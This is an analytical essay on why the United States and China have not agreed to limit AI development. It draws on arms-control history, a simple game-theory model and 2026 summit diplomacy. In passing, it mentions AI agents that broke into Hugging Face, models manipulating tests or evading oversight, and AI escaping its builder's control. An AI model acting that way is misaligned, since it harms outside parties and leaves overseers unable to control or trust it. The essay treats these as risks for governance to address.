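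Treaties can also help to create substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in fridges and spray cans. Industry had promising alternatives, but few were ready for every use, and the original treaty required rich countries only to halve their consumption. The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to finish developing the alternatives, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, much as Trager and colleagues propose for AI from uncertified states, and paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Every country has joined. When emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the rise in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

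The CFC case suggests asking what could replace more advanced AI. Existing models and specialised systems might be enough for much of medicine and business, but they wouldn't reassure a general who thought the other side was secretly building something stronger. Countries had no such military fear about CFCs, which were not weapons.

A military technology can also lose its appeal if it endangers its owner, which was another reason for giving up biological weapons. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape its builder's control, they would have less need of a substitute for it. But knowing the danger may not deter them, since Soviet leaders knew how dangerous plague and smallpox were and still made weapons from them.

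### Where the comparison fails

AI combines several difficulties that earlier negotiators mostly faced one at a time. The essay *The AI power paradox* goes too far, though, in saying that "AI cannot be governed like any previous technology".

The most obvious difference between AI and the technologies covered by earlier treaties is AI's civilian value. Chemical plants are useful too, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. That works because a chemical company can show that it makes pesticide. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the same test could help govern how people use it but would give an inspector little to go on during training. A state that gave up nerve gas also lost almost nothing that its citizens wanted, whereas a halt to AI development might deprive them of new medicines.

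Private companies do most frontier AI development, while governments ran the nuclear weapons projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because companies have to obey courts and pay fines, while a state can break a treaty. They doubt the advantage will last, because governments that grasp the military importance of AI may take over the work or shield the companies from scrutiny. Earlier treaties also usually came after governments had built the weapons and knew roughly what they were giving up. An AI agreement would have to limit systems that don't exist yet, based on forecasts that many experts dispute.

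Arms control has also been slow. An inspected ban on making poison gas came 68 years after the ban on using it. The UN's disarmament conference in Geneva and its predecessors produced a major treaty every few years during the Cold War, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it had produced none for more than 25 years. Delay didn't change the force of a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion while diplomats argued over that limit, but what developers can do with 10²⁴ FLOP changes every year. A treaty on AI would need someone able to revise its limits quickly, and states have rarely given an international body that much authority over their own weapons.

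Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors could then compare its remaining uranium with the records of what its plants had produced, and conclude that little or none was missing. If a government deleted a dangerous model, inspectors could not check for remaining copies in this way, because copying the weights uses up nothing that anyone could measure.

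## Why have the leading states not agreed to limit development?

The United States and China could end up racing to build more powerful AI even if each would prefer that neither did. This can happen without either government being reckless, as long as each believes it would gain by racing while the other held back.

### The race as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can illustrate this simply. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers or let them race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each country, with the American score first and the Chinese score second.

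| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States and China each score the possible outcomes of AI development, with higher scores being better. If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise wouldn't change the result, because each side would still gain by breaking its word.

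Competing companies have the same problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July open letter on pacing, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

Inspections can change the calculation. Suppose each side has a probability *p* of detecting the other's cheating, and starts racing too if it does. The cheat then scores 1 if the other side finds out and 4 if it doesn't, so on average cheating yields

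4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

Restraint yields 3, which is more than cheating yields on average when the probability of detection, *p*, is greater than one-third. On these numbers, inspectors could miss nearly two-thirds of cheating and still deter it, provided they caught the rest quickly. If they discovered it so late that the cheat kept a useful lead and scored 2.5, *p* would have to exceed two-thirds.

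A shared danger could make restraint stable without any inspectors. Suppose a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, would hit the winner of the race along with everyone else, and that this lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2. A government that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back as well. (A disaster would lower the other scores that involve a race too, but the result is the same as long as joining a race still beats being left behind.)

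Mutual racing is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to race gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do. If it puts the chance that the other will hold back at *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is more than a half. Talks and public commitments could help in this game even if nobody can enforce them, since they might make each side more confident that the other will hold back, but they would be useless in the original game.

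### Arguing about the scores

Nobody can measure these scores, and much of the disagreement over an AI treaty is about what they should be. The chance of a disaster probably matters most. If a disaster scores 0, the same as losing the race, racing alone is worth less than 3 only when the probability of disaster is above 25%. If a disaster scores −96, because extinction is so much worse than coming second, a probability above 1% is enough. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, so he would presumably leave the score for racing alone at 4. Amodei would presumably lower it.

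Confidence in winning can also discourage a government from negotiating. If American leaders expect to stay ahead even when both countries race, they may value mutual racing nearly as much as mutual restraint. Truman seems to have thought this way about the atomic bomb. The country that is behind worries instead that an agreement would keep it in second place. Such an agreement might be worth only 2 to it instead of 3, in which case *p* would have to exceed two-thirds to make cheating the worse choice.

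The game also treats each country as a single player, though officials in the same government can disagree. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said his views on restricting chip sales to China differed from those of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government could also sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to control its own ministries, army or companies.

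### Koonin's three obstacles

Koonin thinks the difficulty of verification, national self-interest and AI's many beneficial applications rule out a comprehensive treaty on AI development. His argument about verification implies that *p* is close to zero. That looks too pessimistic for the largest training runs, though not for research or small hidden projects.

He argues that states act out of self-interest and keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate change. Governments negotiated agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, and then some withdrew, quietly revised their targets, or reported compliance while their emissions rose. The costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on identifiable people at home, while the benefits come later and go partly to countries that did nothing.

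Koonin expects AI to be even harder to limit, because a lead in AI brings military power as well as money. It could help a country with spying, cyberattacks, planning and logistics, so the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He also expects democracies to comply openly, while secretive authoritarian states could in effect choose whether to comply, so a treaty would restrain democracies rather than the states that most need restraining.

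In this game, an agreement can fail if cheating is much harder to detect on one side than on the other. Suppose China would have an 80% chance of detecting American cheating, because the United States has a free press and talkative employees, while the United States would have only a 20% chance of detecting Chinese cheating. Cheating would yield 1.6 for the United States and 3.4 for China. The agreement would fail because China would do better by cheating, even though the average chance of detection, 50%, is well above one third. Negotiators therefore have to judge a treaty by how well it checks the more secretive side. Equal rights of inspection may not be enough if one country leaks much more information than the other.

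The climate comparison is weaker. A country that burns more coal suffers only a small part of the extra warming it causes, but a country that lost control of its own AI system might well be the first to suffer. If the danger is real, self-interest gives each government some reason to be careful whatever its rival does. Koonin's account of history is also a little too gloomy, given the success of the Montreal Protocol, though he is right that AI is difficult to limit because of its military value.

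He thinks governments might still accept narrow bans on uses of AI that do great harm and little good, such as lethal weapons without meaningful human control, the design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. His model is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which companies can check against a list of dangerous sequences. Most of these bans would be rules on use, and none would limit how capable a general-purpose model could become.

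Other researchers who have written for the Hoover Institution disagree with him. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson wants a rapid US-China détente built on AI arms control, while Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues would put more effort into a coalition to defend against dangerous AI.

### Would an agreement need trust?

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement doesn't have to rest on trust. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body. She accepts that the United States and China won't soon agree about privacy, censorship or the military use of AI, but she thinks neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe.

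She would therefore have the two governments negotiate when to slow or stop development instead of how fast it should proceed. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop before that capability arrived.

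Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the sensible choice. The same reasoning gives the threshold of one third in the game, and the penalty for getting caught matters as much as the chance of it. If sanctions by other countries lowered a caught cheat's score from 1 to −1, cheating would yield 4 − 5*p* and restraint would be the better choice once *p* exceeded one fifth.

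Her plan would probably be easier to sign than a fixed limit, because it requires no restraint until the warning signs appear. It may be harder to keep, because the restrictions would take effect just when a country thought it was close to a breakthrough, which is when racing alone looks most valuable. Some of the warning signs are also visible only inside the laboratory. A jump in computing power might show up in a data centre's records, but a rival government would need very good access to know how much of a company's research was being done by AI. She answers the claim that the United States and China can't cooperate because they distrust each other, but not the claim that they couldn't detect cheating in time.

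### Would the public accept a limit?

The remaining obstacle Koonin describes is AI's benefits. When governments limited nuclear weapons, he writes, most countries gave up only a weapon. Limiting AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and better weather forecasts. Opponents would include oncologists, farmers and teachers, and he doubts any administration could resist them indefinitely.

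If the benefits of advanced AI are large enough, both countries may gain more from racing each other than from mutual restraint. In that case they would not face a dilemma, and both would be right to race.

Koonin also says that these benefits "are arriving now", which means existing systems are producing many of them. A limit on training more capable models would leave those systems running. The losses could still be very large, but they would mostly be future ones, such as drugs that nobody discovers, and the patients who would have needed those drugs don't know who they are and can't lobby. The people with an immediate reason to fight a limit would be AI companies and their investors, who are far fewer than Koonin's farmers and teachers but much richer.

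Opinion polls so far give his forecast little support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

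In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH. But 50% said AI was good for them personally.

Koonin argues that public resistance in the United States is overwhelmingly about how people use AI, not about whether the country should stay at the frontier. The AP-NORC result is evidence against this because the question was about the pace of development. But someone worried about a particular use of AI, such as self-driving lorries taking their job, might also answer "too quickly". The published results don't show whether people would support a treaty with China, or what they would give up for one. Support could fall once a limit had visible drawbacks, as Koonin predicts.

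The polls also help explain why politicians haven't done more. AP-NORC found that only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. But only 23% trusted the Democrats more on it, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party can't easily win votes on AI when most people don't trust either party more than the other to handle it. And whatever Americans want, a treaty would need the agreement of China's leaders, who don't face competitive national elections.

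### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he added that the country would watch the technology closely. He usually justifies refusing to slow down by saying that China would gain an advantage.

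Leaders of American AI companies have asked for more international cooperation than President Trump wants. The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that countries should cooperate on common standards for testing models and on better disclosure of incidents. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for "responsible pacing" in his own speech.

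The Trump administration seems to object mainly to control by others. It has been willing to intervene at home, and in June it revoked public access to one of Anthropic's models. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also says that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This is a stronger reason to refuse limits that apply only to Americans than to refuse limits that also apply to China, because an effective agreement would slow the Chinese models too.

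China's language is much more favourable to international rules. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop and use it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

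China supports international rules, but neither its 2023 initiative nor the organisation Li proposed would cap training. Both put at least as much weight on spreading AI to more countries as on regulating it. The initiative also opposes using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries, which is fairly clearly aimed at American chip controls. China has good reason to favour rules that would loosen those controls, but less reason to accept a cap while the United States is ahead. Still, its public position leaves more room for negotiation than Trump's, though nobody will know how much until an American government makes a serious offer.

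Earlier summits also failed to get the United States and China to agree on a common programme. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, a general statement about AI risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, but not China, among the signatories of the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement. China signed the 2025 Paris statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but the United States and Britain declined to, as The Brussels Times reported in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The Paris statement was mostly about access, sustainability and market concentration, so it wouldn't have limited development even if every country had signed it.

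### Three summits in 2026, and a fourth to come

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

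Such a channel could be valuable without slowing AI development. Suppose an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were responsible. The American government can't warn China about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the channel would work much better if companies had to report such incidents quickly to their own governments.

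In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would apply to the development stage, but only by sharing testing methods. Bessent warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

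After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and that AI shouldn't be able to launch a major operation on its own. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI, which would continue.

The Chinese account is more cautious. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to a Czech article, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's report doesn't mention specific limits on military systems, so it is unclear whether the presidents agreed on a rule or only expressed a similar view. TechRadar's *Trump and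 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. They would have to decide, for instance, whether an officer could approve a whole operation at once or must confirm each strike.

If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would govern how armies use AI systems and leave both countries free to build more capable ones. Neither government reported any limit on development. On the same day, at the main Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes.

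The result resembles what Koonin predicted in June. The two governments agreed on restraint in a narrow military use, where they had little to give up, and avoided the question of who may build what. Koonin also wanted such agreements to be verifiable, but this one so far isn't.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but a limit on AI development would be a surprising outcome. The summit's host has just rejected global rules. Deregulation is also one of the host's main themes for the meeting, along with energy security and new technologies, according to the Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to a Russian newspaper report, Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit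 in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's wider agenda. That leaves the two leaders time to talk, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### What can middle powers do?

Most other countries have no frontier laboratory to restrain, but they would share the consequences of an accident in another country's laboratory. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

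The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This last request comes closest to governing development, because a model can cross a threshold before its release. But the statement doesn't say that the institution could stop development.

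The statement calling for global oversight of frontier AI models binds nobody, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign it at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and neither did Russia. These are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each can veto a binding resolution. The UN General Assembly could set up a new body without them, but it couldn't force them to let inspectors in.

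Middle powers also disagree about what the problem is. According to Xinhua, President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models, and that every region should have its own computing power and language models. Brazil's president complained that a few companies were bypassing the UN in "a race with no ethical boundaries". South Korea's president worried mainly that the benefits would be unequal. A cap might please the Brazilian president but would obstruct Macron's plan, especially if it stopped newcomers at a level that American companies had already passed. This is probably why the leaders insisted in their statement on not widening the gap between countries in access to AI.

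Each country could act on its own territory. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants every government to adopt the following measures:

- licences for AI companies, both before development and before release;
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself;
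- exclusion from the market for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

If Kenya or Denmark halted work on self-improving AI, it would have almost no effect today, because nobody there is close to building it. A halt might be useful later by making it harder for a company to move abroad to escape American or Chinese rules. Criminal liability could have a more immediate effect, since an executive who faced prosecution in 20 countries would have difficulty travelling. Excluding a company from the market is in principle a stronger threat, but governments that need its models to defend their own computers may hesitate to carry it out.

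A few middle powers control something the leading states need. The Dutch prime minister signed the call, and his country could in principle stop ASML from selling its chipmaking machines to anyone whose government rejected limits. This would not affect chips and machines already in use, and ASML itself depends on American components, so the United States could retaliate. Other signatories are also tied to the American supply chain. Norway, which helped to launch the call, has joined Pax Silica, a group including the United States, Japan, Britain and India that works to secure chips and raw materials, according to Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains*. Norwegian officials hope membership will give their companies better market access, so Norway has something to lose by confronting the United States, the group's largest member.

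Technical help is a more realistic role. Singapore has an AI Safety Institute that develops tests for advanced models, and CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI highlighted the institute's work in an article on safety standards. Some proposed ways to check compliance need a data centre that both the United States and China trust, and neither is likely to trust one run by the other. A country on reasonable terms with both could host it, train inspectors and test the equipment before there is a treaty. This would not persuade Trump or Xi to accept a limit, but it could raise the chance of detecting cheating, and so make a limit easier to accept if one of their successors wanted it.
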